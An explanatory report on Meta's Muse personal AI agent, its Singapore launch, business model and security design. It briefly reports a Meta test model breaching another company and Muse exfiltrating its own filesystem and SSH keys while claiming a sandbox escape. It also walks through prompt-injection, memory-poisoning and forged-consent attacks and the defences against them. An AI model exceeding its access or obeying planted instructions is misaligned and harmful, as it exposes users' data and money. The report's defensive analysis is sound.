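# Meta's Muse personal AI agent in Singapore: the October 2026 launch, its safety, and the rules that apply

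## What did Meta launch in Singapore in October 2026?

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions, such as clicking, sending and buying, as well as answering in text. A personal agent does this for one person, across that person's accounts. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Singapore on 28 October. Users can ask it to compare prices, book flights and restaurant tables, handle email, or watch for something over several weeks and report back.

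Most of this requires access to the user's inbox, calendar and shopping accounts, and some requires access to their money. Meta is betting that people in Singapore will grant that access. Siew (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent goes live in Singapore as concerns deepen*, observed that handing over one's emails, airline account and e-commerce details takes far more trust than asking an AI a question or having it write an essay.

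### Booking dinner for four

If a user asks a chatbot for a Friday dinner for four, somewhere central with vegetarian dishes, it replies with a list of restaurants, perhaps with opening hours and phone numbers. The user still has to check her calendar, book a table online and tell the other three. The Associated Press likewise wrote in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (ABC News, 2026) that chatbots answer questions and retrieve information but take no action on the user's behalf.

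Muse can carry the same request through to a reservation. If the user has let it read her calendar, it can check that Friday evening is free. It can then search for restaurants, open a booking page, fill in the name and party size, and submit the form. Meta says Muse must show her an approval prompt, an on-screen request for permission, before it emails the three friends or pays for anything.

Muse reaches a restaurant, shop or airline through either a connector or a web browser. A connector is a direct link through which Muse can read from or act in the user's account on a service that permits it, such as Gmail or Shopee. Once the user signs in and grants access, Muse typically exchanges data with the service without loading the web pages a human customer would see. In a browser, Muse loads pages, reads them and fills in forms, much as a person does.

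The browser is more widely useful than the connectors because it works on sites whose owners have no arrangement with Meta. Muse can find dining slots, reserve tables and look for deals without any direct integration, Koh reported in *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (2026), the Straits Times launch story. The browser is also less reliable, because a login page can stop it and the site's owner may not want it there. In the dinner example, a connector to ShopBack, a cashback service, could bring up restaurants where the user already has a deal, but Muse would have to use the browser to book a restaurant with no connector.

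Muse does this browsing on a virtual machine, a computer defined in software, and not on the user's phone. One physical server can host many virtual machines, each with its own operating system, files and programs, and each separate from the others. Meta gives every user one in its cloud, called Muse Secure VM, and keeps both the agent and the user's data on it, according to *Introducing Muse*, the company's release of 8 September. Muse can therefore keep working after the user closes the app. If the restaurant is full, she can put her phone away while Muse looks for a cancellation.

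An agent that reads other people's web pages, emails and messages is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in them to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attack is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and can treat the page's contents as a request from the user. For example, someone could plant a line in a restaurant review telling any AI agent that reads it to forward the user's recent emails to a certain address. An agent with permission to send mail could carry out that instruction unless something else stopped it, while a chatbot with no access to the inbox could do little more than give a strange answer.

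### Dates and countries

The launch took place on Wednesday 28 October, Singapore time. Koh's story appeared at 8.35 am that day and quotes a statement that Nicole Tan, managing director of Meta Singapore, made the same day. It was then 5.35 pm on 27 October in California, where Meta has its headquarters, which is most likely why some reports put the launch on the 27th.

Accounts of the earlier launches disagree on a point that the clock cannot explain. Koh gives 8 September as the debut in both the United States and Canada. Meta's statements show that Canada came later:

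- On 8 September Meta announced a rollout in the US and named no other country. The same day Quintet (2026), in *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent*, noted that Canada's App Store did not list the app.
- On 11 September Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was still promising Canada the agent "very soon", according to Vegvari (2026), in *Meta Says Its New Muse AI Agent Is Coming to Canada*.
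- On 18 September, at 3.12 pm Pacific time, Meta posted on X that Muse had "made it to Canada" and sent Canadians to its website for the download. Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*, recorded the post.

Muse launched in Canada ten days after the United States. It reached Japan, its first market outside North America, on Friday 23 October, according to Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan*. Singapore followed five days later, fifty days after the American launch. It was the fourth country to get Muse and, as Hutchinson noted in *Meta’s Muse AI agents are now available to users in Singapore* (2026), the first in Southeast Asia.

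Meta then brought Muse to the United Kingdom in November. On 7 December, Vegvari (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* that the app was appearing in European app stores, with users in Romania and Germany among the first to see it, and that Meta had not yet announced anything. Meta published its formal notice for the EU, *Meet Muse* (2026), about an hour later.

### Platforms, age limit and price

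People in Singapore can get Muse from Apple's App Store or the Google Play Store, or use it in a web browser at muse.ai. Users in the United States can also message it in WhatsApp. Koh does not list WhatsApp among the Singapore options, so it may not have been available there at launch.

The Associated Press report on the US launch, carried by ABC News, describes Muse as a product for people aged 18 and over. Koh gives no minimum age for Singapore. Meta may well apply the same limit everywhere, and 18 is the best available guess.

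Muse is free up to a weekly usage limit. Subscribers get a larger allowance of tokens or credits, the units in which Meta meters use, at prices Koh puts between S$22 and S$139. Koh does not state the billing period, but it is presumably monthly, as it is in America, where plans cost US$20 and US$100 a month according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

It is hard to judge from outside how much people can do with the free version. Meta told The Straits Times that the weekly limit covers most of what people need. Wang told Axios that the "vast majority" of users should manage on the free tier, and that subscriptions help pay the computing costs of heavy users. Both statements come from the company selling the subscriptions, and neither gives the size of the limit. A task that requires Muse to go through dozens of web pages will presumably use much more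 of the allowance than a reminder to carry an umbrella, so some free users could reach the limit much sooner than others.

### The local partners

Meta announced eight partners for Singapore, which together cover a good part of what a household there buys online. Shopee and Lazada are online marketplaces, Grab is a ride-hailing and payment app, and ShopBack pays members cashback on purchases made through it. The other four are in travel: Singapore Airlines and the booking services Agoda, Klook and Trip.com.

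Several reports conflate announced partners with working connectors. On launch day Koh wrote that users would be able to connect the eight services "progressively". CNA's *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026) likewise reports that some connector features would arrive after the launch. Two of the eight partners have confirmed working connectors.

ShopBack announced its Muse connector on 28 October, the day Muse launched, for members in Singapore using the app or website. FinWave Japan's *ShopBackがMetaのAI「Muse」と接続、シンガポールでキャッシュバック付き買い物支援* (2026), a Japanese-language report of the company's release, describes how it works. A member selects ShopBack on Muse's connector screen and signs in, or types "Connect ShopBack" in the chat. She can then ask, for example, for a December flight to Tokyo with cashback included. Muse compares offers from ShopBack's travel partners, shows each price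 with its cashback, and provides the tracking link ShopBack needs to credit her. She can book through the link herself or approve the purchase and let Muse complete it. If she asks whether to buy something now or wait, Muse checks which shop pays the most cashback, and it can alert her shortly before a shop's rate rises. It also warns her about things that would void the cashback, such as an incompatible promotional code.

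Two days later, on 30 October, Agoda confirmed that a connector was live for users in Singapore and Japan. It links Muse to Agoda's AI travel assistant, so users can look for destinations, book hotels and manage an itinerary from the Muse chat. Agoda's release does not give the date the connector went live, so it is unclear whether users had it at launch.

The same release describes Agoda as the first travel platform in the region with an active Muse connector. If that is right, Klook and Trip.com did not have one on 30 October. The claim is weaker evidence about Singapore Airlines, since Agoda may not count an airline as a travel platform, and it is no evidence about Shopee, Lazada or Grab. The launch coverage supports saying only that connectors for these six companies were on the way.

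In late November it was still unclear which connectors worked. Meta held a free public event at New Bahru in Singapore on 21 and 22 November, where visitors could try the agent before giving it access to anything of their own. DANAMIC's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Free to Test at New Bahru* (2026) lists all eight companies as local partners that Muse links up with, without separating working connectors from those still to come. Meta's material for the event suggested local errands such as booking a Chinese New Year reunion dinner and watching the price of a gift until the 12 December online sales.

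The local partners supplement the connectors that Muse offers elsewhere. Koh mentions Gmail, Instagram and the user's calendar, and Vegvari adds Outlook and Spotify. These connectors probably matter more than the shopping apps for many everyday requests, since Muse cannot plan around a person's week without access to their schedule.

### Was Muse the first of its kind?

Meta calls Muse "the world's first personal AI agent built for everyone", and used the line for both its American and Singapore launches. DANAMIC attributes the phrase to Meta, which seems right. Koh makes a narrower claim in the newspaper, without attributing it to Meta, that Muse is the first personal agent designed for the mainstream consumer market. The argument is that two rivals, OpenAI's Dots and the open-source agent OpenClaw, have both concentrated on office work and software development.

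The contrast has some basis. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had wanted agents in a more accessible form than OpenClaw, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Meta advertises Muse as needing no technical experience to set up. Siew also says the earlier agents were used inside companies or by developers and enthusiasts.

But Muse had competitors besides Dots and OpenClaw. Blake described Muse as essentially Meta's version of Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXAI, which the same Canadian news site had covered as an iPad download on 6 September, two days before Muse appeared anywhere. In September, Google also turned its experimental assistant, CC, into an agent that up to six family members can share for calendars, school schedules and errands, which is hard to call office software. "Everyone" was also an exaggeration, because Muse had reached only four countries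 by the end of October. Muse was certainly early among agents for the general public, and Meta released it faster and more widely than an experiment, but whether it was first depends mostly on whether one counts Grok Bot.

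## Why is Meta building a personal agent, and why did Singapore come early?

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising on its social apps. It hopes Muse will become another product with billions of users, earning money mainly from what those users buy. Its reasons for bringing Muse to Singapore so early are less clear, because most explanations are outsiders' guesses.

### From "personal superintelligence" to Muse

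Superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Zuckerberg wants Meta to build a "personal" kind, which would help each person with their own goals. In October 2025 he told investors that he was focused on building it "for everyone", along with apps and devices that would improve billions of people's lives, according to the call transcript that Meta (2025) published. Meta already had 3.5 billion people using at least one of its apps every day.

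In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a language model that Kim (2026), on the blog Alvinology, described as a major step toward personal superintelligence. At first Meta let only selected partners build on it, through a private preview. Muse is the agent, which relies on a language model to decide what to click, type or ask next.

By its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Meta had made the model generally available to outside developers and upgraded it to version 1.1. Zuckerberg praised its skill at computer use (operating software through the screen), tool use (calling on other programs) and understanding images as well as text. An agent needs all of these to book a table on an unfamiliar website. He saw a "very big opportunity" in several types of agent and put personal agents first (Meta, 2026). He told investors that such agents would soon work around the clock on people's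 health, relationships, finances or whatever else they wanted.

Wang made the same connection when version 1.3 came out, in an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*. He said the version's usability improvements would help with the personal agents Zuckerberg had been describing. He also said that Meta, unlike other leading laboratories, had not yet had to pause any work over safety. But Meta had had its own incident, in which a model being tested breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access.

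Zuckerberg also made the case to the public in an essay of about 6,500 words. According to Axios, he presented a personal agent as a key next step and suggested that Meta would offer more privacy than it had with earlier AI products. In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, Constantin (2026) linked Muse to the essay, which appeared over the summer, and reported Zuckerberg's forecast that billions of people would have a personal agent within five years. The forecast covers personal agents in general, so it could come true even if most people used a rival's.

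When Muse appeared in September, Wang called it an early but big step toward personal superintelligence. He told Axios that the full vision is AI that helps people accomplish their goals, pursue their passions and build things they otherwise never would have. Almost any useful AI product would fit that description. In its first weeks, people mostly used Muse for shopping.

### Ten million accounts

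On the third-quarter earnings call on 21 October, Zuckerberg said that Americans and Canadians had opened over 10 million Muse accounts in the six weeks after the US launch, and that a quarter of these users turned to the agent every day (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). That would be roughly 2.5 million daily users.

He added that this was more than twice the level at which Threads, Meta's rival to X, had started. He was most likely comparing the share of people who came back every day, which would mean that Muse started far smaller than Threads but kept a larger share of its users. He can hardly have meant the number of accounts, since Threads passed 100 million sign-ups within a week of its launch in 2023.

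The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published some weeks after the launch, cites internal Meta data showing that more than 4 million people were using Muse each week, and more than 3 million of them were giving it at least one prompt. The remaining million or so perhaps only read reminders or checked on tasks they had set earlier. If Muse already had close to 10 million accounts by then, fewer than half of their owners were active in a given week.

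Coverage differs on what these numbers measure. Hutchinson wrote that Muse had 10 million downloads in the first month and that more than 25% of users asked it for help with deals and purchases. Osmonbekov wrote that 10 million people had set up an agent, which takes more commitment than a download, and that a quarter use it daily. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, also wrote of 10 million people setting up accounts. Hutchinson and Osmonbekov agree that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was more than US$200.

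All of this describes North America before Muse reached Singapore. Ten million accounts is equal to about 2.6% of the combined population of the United States and Canada. At the same rate, Singapore's roughly six million people would open around 160,000 accounts in six weeks. This is only a rough guide, since Singaporeans may adopt Muse faster or slower than North Americans did.

Meta has since launched Muse in much larger markets. According to *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026), Muse reached the United Kingdom on or about 24 November on iPhone, Android, the web and WhatsApp, with support for local retailers and travel services. It reached the European Union on 7 December, where Meta advertised it with a ski weekend in the French Alps, Christmas gifts from Berlin, and a search in Milan for fashion from the user's saved Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook.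 In the Milan example, people get the idea of buying something from one Meta product and use another to find it.

### Three ways to make money from Muse

The subscriptions already bring in some money. If one in twenty of 10 million accounts took the US$20 monthly plan, Meta would take in US$120 million a year, which is very little for a company with quarterly revenue of US$64.6 billion.

Meta expects more from commissions. In September, Wang told Axios only that the company was exploring commerce opportunities, but on the October call Zuckerberg said Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale.

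Zuckerberg told the analysts that Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its apps, and that he expected Muse to exceed that over time. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) also highlights this expectation. It is ambitious. If the fee were 5%, to take a figure purely for illustration, Meta would earn US$10 on a US$200 purchase and would need 30 such purchases a year to make US$300 from one person. Few households buy something at that price every twelve days. Travel could bring in more per purchase, because hotels commonly pay booking sites a much higher percentage.

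Zuckerberg said Stripe, which processes Muse's payments, had to raise credit limits in the first week because sales volumes were "above what any of us expected". He did not say how much higher they were. People who install a shopping agent in its first week are also probably keener buyers than those who will try it later.

Meta needs shops to cooperate if it is to collect commissions widely. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, told analysts that Meta was working with Shopify, Walmart and other partners on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would define how a consumer's agent deals securely with a business's agent. Li expects agents to stop navigating websites as a person would. She conceded that adoption "will likely be uneven" among businesses that worry about losing their relationship with customers. Some large companies already refuse outside agents.

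A commission also gives Meta a financial interest in where people shop. Osmonbekov pointed out that the arrangement would give Meta more influence over which sellers consumers discover and where they spend. Someone who asks Muse for the cheapest running shoes wants the lowest price from any shop, but Meta would earn nothing if the cheapest shop paid no fee. Meta could address this conflict by ranking offers without regard to fees and letting outsiders check that it does.

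If Meta brings the fee to Singapore, it will face companies that already make their money from commissions. ShopBack, for example, receives a commission from shops and passes part of it to its members as cashback. If Meta also charged a fee for Muse on the same sale, the money would have to come from the shop, ShopBack or, indirectly, the customer.

Advertising brought in US$63.1 billion in the third quarter, about 98% of Meta's revenue. Wang told Axios that Muse carries no advertising, and Meta has promised to keep conversations with the agent out of its advertising systems. Constantin called Meta's promises on advertising revocable, which seems fair. Meta has a strong reason to keep them while it is asking people for access to their inboxes, but that reason could weaken once people depend on the agent, particularly if commissions bring in less than Meta expects.

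### What Meta is spending

Meta expects its capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived equipment and buildings, to reach US$135–145 billion in 2026, up from US$72.2 billion in 2025. Osmonbekov reported that Meta spent almost US$35 billion of this in the third quarter, driven by AI servers, data centres and networks. Free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus US$2.1 billion.

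Muse's possible income is small for now compared with these sums. If all 10 million account holders paid US$20 a month, Meta would take in US$2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of its planned capital expenditure. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the same data centres also support Meta's advertising and its other AI products.

Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, blamed both AI spending and legal settlements for the pressure on profit. Meta (2026) reported an operating margin of 20% for the quarter, down from 40% a year earlier. But that included a US$9.89 billion charge, which Veiga linked to an agreement with 48 American states over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 35%, so AI can account for only a minor part of the fall.

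To lower the cost of running Muse, Zuckerberg plans to make it use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year, and he hopes for large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the October call. Meta has not met either target yet. A tenfold saving would matter most for free users, who use Meta's computing power but pay nothing directly.

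Meta can afford to wait for Muse to make money because its advertising revenue is still growing and pays for the experiment. That is probably why it offers most of Muse for free and has moved into new countries so quickly.

### Why Singapore?

Singapore is by far the smallest market Muse has entered, so Meta is unlikely to have chosen it for the number of users. Singapore also got Muse only about four weeks before the United Kingdom and less than six weeks before the EU. The choice is more interesting within Southeast Asia, where Meta put Singapore ahead of Indonesia and the Philippines, even though far more people use its apps in those countries.

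Meta's public remarks at the launch were mostly about the product. In the statement Koh quoted, Tan, the head of Meta Singapore, called Muse a personal agent "built to help make everyday life easier", a description that would apply equally well in any country.

Hutchinson suggested that Meta may have picked Singapore for commercial reasons. Southeast Asia is a key growth area for Meta, which in September named Dhruv Vohra to lead its business there. People in the region have also become increasingly receptive to shopping inside social apps, and shopping is what people most often do with Muse. His guess is reasonable, though buying something seen in a video is quite different from letting software choose and pay. Siew, writing in Singapore the day after the launch, expected privacy and safety concerns to stop some people from letting such assistants run their lives.

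The local companies may be a better explanation. Grab, ShopBack and the parent company of Shopee are all headquartered in Singapore and operate in several neighbouring countries. If Meta gets its connectors working with them in Singapore, it can probably reuse much of that work elsewhere in the region. Agoda's connector opened to users in both Singapore and Japan, which suggests that such reuse is possible. It would also help that Singapore's main working language is English, in which Meta had already built and tested Muse. Incomes are also high enough for purchases of US$200 to be fairly common. These are inferences from the market and the partner list, and Meta may have had other reasons.

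Meta also had a working relationship with the Singapore government. It had run the Llama Incubator Program, named after its earlier family of openly released models, with several public bodies, including IMDA, which publishes Singapore's AI governance frameworks. Meta said the programme would support 100 organisations and incubate 40 of them, and called it the company's first in the Asia-Pacific region. The programme was for start-ups, smaller businesses and public agencies that wanted to build their own tools, so it is weak evidence about a consumer agent that reads people's email.

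OpenAI also chose Singapore for its first Applied AI Lab outside the United States and plans more than 200 roles there over the next few years, according to *OpenAI Launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a release from the government's Economic Development Board. Much of what attracted Meta to Singapore was probably just as attractive to its competitors.

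## How does Muse carry out a task?

Suppose a user in Singapore has an email from an airline offering a S$900 return fare to Tokyo. She opens the Muse app and types, "Find me a cheaper flight to Tokyo and book it." Muse then has to read her email, check her calendar, search websites run by strangers and spend her money. Meta designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker may mislead it during a task, and much of the system exists to limit the damage.

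*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) gives the fullest account of that system. Sheasha is a software engineer and vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, so he is describing his own product. His account covers Muse as it was at the American launch on 8 September, and Meta may have changed details before the Singapore launch.

### From the message to a plan

The user's message goes from her phone directly to her own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The machine runs the Linux operating system and has a browser and enough power for Muse to write and run its own programs. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) describes it as an 8 GB server, presumably meaning 8 GB of memory. It adds that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work gives its users a server of the same size, so the private machine is less unusual than the praise for Muse suggested.

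A program on the user's machine, called the harness, sends the user's message and any other information needed for the task to a language model running elsewhere. The model replies with a next step, such as searching the inbox for fares to Tokyo. The harness carries out the step and sends back the result, and the model replies with another step. This repeats until the task is finished or Muse needs something from the user.

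As a result, some of her data has to leave the virtual machine even when Muse is working normally. The machine holds the master copy of what she puts into Muse, but Sheasha says that Muse sends "limited data" out for inference (running the model) and telemetry (technical reports on how the system is working). To compare a new fare with the one in her inbox, the model has to receive at least part of that email.

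For the Tokyo request, Muse would probably look up the S$900 offer, check which dates are free, and then start searching. Meta trained the model for long jobs like this, including following instructions over many steps and using tools without having seen worked examples. Muse can also split the job among subagents, which are extra agents it starts to work in parallel. One could check budget airlines while another looks at flights sold with a hotel.

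### The sealed compartment

Sheasha describes the virtual machine as "two isolated security domains on one box". Muse runs in a sealed compartment, along with the user's working files and every program it uses for the user. The programs that guard the user's logins and check outgoing traffic run on the same machine but outside the compartment. Meta separates them because Muse handles text from strangers inside the compartment, so an attack is most likely to succeed there.

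Meta builds the compartment with systemd-nspawn, a tool that runs one Linux system inside another. Muse can act as administrator inside it and install or delete anything there, but the machine outside treats that administrator as a user without special rights. Meta also withholds two powers that would be particularly useful to an attacker: inspecting other programs while they run, which might expose a password in their memory, and reconfiguring the network, which might open a route around the checks.

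The separation is weaker than that between two physical computers. This type of compartment shares its kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine around it, so a serious kernel flaw could let an attacker through. Researchers have demonstrated a takeover of a user's cloud machine, using flaws that the security firm NebuSec says are now fixed, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026).

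In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes telling Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to his Google Drive, which it did. The unpacked archive was 6.8 GB and held Linux system files, Muse's internal documentation, code for its integrations, memory files, logs of the agent's activity, and SSH keys, which programs use to log in to other computers. Muse also made a claim in the chat about escaping from the compartment, but James did not demonstrate an escape. The export fits Sheasha's description fairly well, because Muse could read a complete Linux system that appears to have been the one assigned to it.

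### Using a login without seeing it

Before Muse can look for the S$900 offer, the user must connect her email. Meta lets her choose whether Muse can only read her mail or also send messages for her. Read access is enough to find a flight. She can change the setting later or disconnect the account.

Each connector comes with a "skill", a set of detailed instructions that Meta wrote to help Muse use that service well. Muse can also write connectors for services that Meta has not covered, if those services let other programs communicate with them. That could help in Singapore until the remaining partners' connectors arrive.

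An email service normally requires an outside program to present a secret credential showing that it has permission. Muse never receives the real credential and instead uses a stand-in token, a string of characters that represents the credential inside the system and is useless elsewhere. When Muse sends a request to the email service, software outside the compartment supplies the real credential. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, calls these stand-ins "surrogate tokens" and reports that Meta keeps the originals in encrypted vaults. Meta says the same protection covers passwords that a person types into Muse's browser.

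With stand-in tokens, an attacker who tricks Muse into printing out everything it has on the user's email login gets nothing he can use on his own computer. But he may not need the login, because Muse can already read the inbox, and an attacker who controls Muse can make it do so for him. Stand-in tokens don't prevent this, so the defence has to control what leaves the machine.

### Searching pages written by strangers

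Muse now has a price to beat and free dates. It can compare flights through ShopBack's connector or open airline and travel sites in its browser. Most of the text on those sites comes from people neither the user nor Meta knows, and any of it could contain a prompt injection.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, described the underlying problem more than a year before Muse appeared. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent all three together of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft of data, because an attacker uses the untrusted content to give the agent instructions, needs private data to steal, and receives it through the outside connection.

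Willison wrote that the companies selling language models "are not going to save us" and that users should avoid the combination themselves. Muse users can hardly do that, because the Tokyo request alone requires access to an inbox and unfamiliar websites, and the ability to submit a booking. Muse would be much less useful if it lacked any one of these.

To stop attacks from working, Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection. A separate service outside the compartment also inspects the main model's inputs and outputs, using its own models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). These defences probably catch many attacks, but they depend on recognising an attack, and attackers can keep rewording theirs until one gets through. Sheasha does not expect the defences to be perfect, and writes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and that attackers will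 sometimes target it through the data it reads. On launch day, Meta opened its bug bounty to everyone. The bounty pays people who report security flaws, with up to US$130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

### What Sentinel allows

Suppose Muse finds a suitable flight for S$640. To book it, Muse has to send the user's name, passport details and payment to a travel site. Sentinel must approve anything that leaves her machine for the internet, and it can allow the request, deny it or ask her.

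SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, explains that Sentinel tries to match outgoing data to an existing policy that authorises it. A standing policy could allow Muse to load a public page of fares without asking her, but a purchase always needs her permission under Meta's rules. Nothing written on a web page changes these fixed policies, so a check against them is much harder for a page to mislead than a second chatbot judging each case on its merits would be. Meta's announcement makes Sentinel sound like such a chatbot by calling it an "agent".

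The risk of a request also changes during a task. Loading a travel site reveals little about the user before Muse opens her inbox, but could leak her email afterwards. A web address can carry extra text at the end, which whoever runs the site can read, so a misled agent could give away a passport number just by opening a page. Meta's design therefore tracks whether Muse has accessed private data. Once it has, Muse loses the automatic permission it had before and may need the user's approval for the same request.

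Computer scientists call the general method information flow control. The system attaches labels to data, such as "confidential" or "untrusted", and uses them to decide what an agent may do next. Microsoft, which has researched the method for AI agents, gives two examples of rules the system can enforce: untrusted data may never influence a consequential action, and data may go only to destinations that its confidentiality label allows. Both rules hold even if an attacker deceives the model, because the attacker cannot alter the labels.

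Meta's tracking resembles the second rule. If Meta applied the first rule strictly, Muse could not carry out the Tokyo request, because its choice of flight should depend on the fares on a travel site, which are untrusted data. A person then has to check the choice.

Most useful errands involve private data almost from the start. If Sentinel asked for approval on every page after that, many users would soon approve requests without reading them. Microsoft argues that good labels can reduce the interruptions, because the system can then ask the user only when, for example, someone new might see her information. The balance between asking too often and too rarely matters more for Muse than for most software, since its users are ordinary consumers who want to hand over a chore.

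### The approval prompt and the record

The user now gets a prompt to approve the S$640 flight. Meta keeps the language model out of this exchange by sending the prompt and her answer over a route that Muse cannot write to.

Letting her type "yes" in the chat would be unsafe, though simpler, because the model can mistake a web page's text for hers. A travel site could include a sentence saying that the customer had already agreed to the purchase, and a misled model might pass this on as her consent. With the separate route, an attacker can at most make Muse request something, and a person still has to answer the request.

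This protects her from forged consent but not from her own mistakes. She may look only at the price and miss that the flight lands at two in the morning or that the fare excludes luggage. A misled Muse might also steer her to a particular seller's worse offer and describe it as the cheapest available, and her approval would still be genuine. She is safer if she reads the prompt as carefully as the last page of any online booking.

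Once she approves, Muse can pay with a single-use card, complete the booking and report back in the chat. Meta also gives her an audit trail, which it describes as a complete list of what Muse has done and plans to do. She could use it to check which sites Muse visited before choosing the S$640 fare, or to notice a planned step she does not want. The trail is most useful for the many small actions that Sentinel allows without a prompt, because she would otherwise have no reason to know about them.

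The approval rules describe how Meta intends Muse to behave, but Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warned that an agent with access to a lot of personal data may act in unexpected ways.

### Muse and the "Rule of Two"

Meta had published a standard for judging agents like Muse about ten months before it launched one. On 31 October 2025 Meta introduced the "Agents Rule of Two", which drew on Willison's trifecta and on a similarly named security policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

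- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", meaning that the benefit comes from limiting what the agent can do and does not depend on a model spotting the attack.

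Meta illustrated the problem with an email assistant that can read the whole inbox and send mail. An attacker sends it a message containing hidden instructions, and it forwards private messages to the attacker. This assistant has all three properties. Muse with full email access has them too, along with a browser and a means of payment.

Muse therefore fails the basic test and has to rely on the exception. On paper, it has a good case for qualifying. Once Muse has read the user's inbox and a few travel sites, it has the first two properties, and the tracking withdraws automatic permission for outgoing requests. If a person then approves everything that could send the user's data somewhere new, Muse acts externally only under supervision, as the rule requires. The case is weaker wherever a standing policy still lets requests through after Muse has accessed private data. Some such policies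 are probably unavoidable, because Muse could hardly use the user's calendar if she had to approve every check.

Choosing read-only email gives partial protection. Muse then cannot send mail in her name, so the attack on the email assistant fails in its simplest form. But a misled agent can still use the browser to send out what it has read, so Sentinel has to guard that route.

The rule also counts properties within a session, whereas Muse keeps memories from one session to the next. If a malicious page caused Muse to save a false "preference", such as always booking through a certain site, that preference could influence a task weeks later, even if the task involved no untrusted page. Sentinel and the approval prompt would still apply to Muse's actions, but the user would find it harder to see why Muse was proposing them. Someone applying the Rule of Two to the later session alone would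 miss the source of the danger.

### Memory, suggestions and work in the background

Memory is a large part of Meta's pitch for Muse. The agent is supposed to remember what matters to a user, including details she mentioned only once, and to use them without being reminded. After learning from the Tokyo booking that she prefers morning departures, it could look for those first next time. She can tell it to "forget" anything that is wrong or that she would rather it did not know. The memory files in James's export suggest that Muse stores at least some of what it remembers as ordinary files on the user's machine.

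Muse also uses its memory to make unprompted suggestions. In Meta's example, a user has saved a recipe video on Instagram, and Muse turns it into a shopping list. It can then propose a menu for her dinner party that accounts for her friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Axios described the agent as more proactive than a typical chatbot, and reported that users can name it, give it an avatar and change how it communicates. A suggestion is only text in the chat, so a poor one does little harm. If she accepts it, Muse still needs her permission to send the invitations or buy the groceries.

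Muse can schedule jobs to run at set times, whether or not the app is open. If there had been no flight under S$900, she could have asked Muse to check fares every morning and tell her when one appeared. Muse also checks with her when it needs permission, which can take too long when prices change quickly. It might find a S$600 fare at 3 a.m. that sells out by 6 a.m., before she has approved the purchase.

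### Which model does Muse use?

Meta said at the September launch that Muse ran on Muse Spark, then its most capable model. *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), a guide by the software company eesel, identifies the version as 1.3.

On 12 October, sixteen days before the Singapore launch, Meta released a stronger model for personal and professional agents. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) highlights two features, Active Memory and Active Focus, meant to help the model keep track of what matters to a person and work towards her goals. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) also emphasises remembering details and working through complex tasks. Both abilities would help with a job like the fare watch, where Muse must remember for weeks which dates and prices the user will accept.

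Meta built Muse Wonder for personal agents, so Muse in Singapore probably runs on it rather than the older model, at least for harder tasks. Meta may still use a cheaper model for simple reminders, since it wants to spend less on computing for free users. Sentinel and the stored logins are separate from the model, so Meta can replace the model without rebuilding either.

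## How reliably does Muse do what its user wants?

Muse is good at finding information and watching for changes, but less reliable when it has to change a booking, pay for something or deal with another person. The evidence for this is limited to a few journalists' tests, most covering only a handful of tasks, and some incidents whose details Meta and its users dispute.

### Tests in Singapore

When Koh tried Muse for The Straits Times, it reserved a restaurant table easily but could not cancel the reservation. Muse tried to log in to an account that did not exist on Chope, a restaurant-booking platform.

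Cancelling should be easier than booking, since Muse already had the restaurant, the time and the name. It apparently acted as if everyone with a booking also has an account. Many booking sites let guests reserve without one and send them a link to change the booking, so a person would probably have looked for a confirmation message next. Some restaurants charge for no-shows, so it's worth checking that a cancellation has gone through.

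Muse also suggested a restaurant that had recently closed. Google's information was out of date, and a person relying on it would have made the same mistake. Such a mistake does little harm if the user finds out before leaving home.

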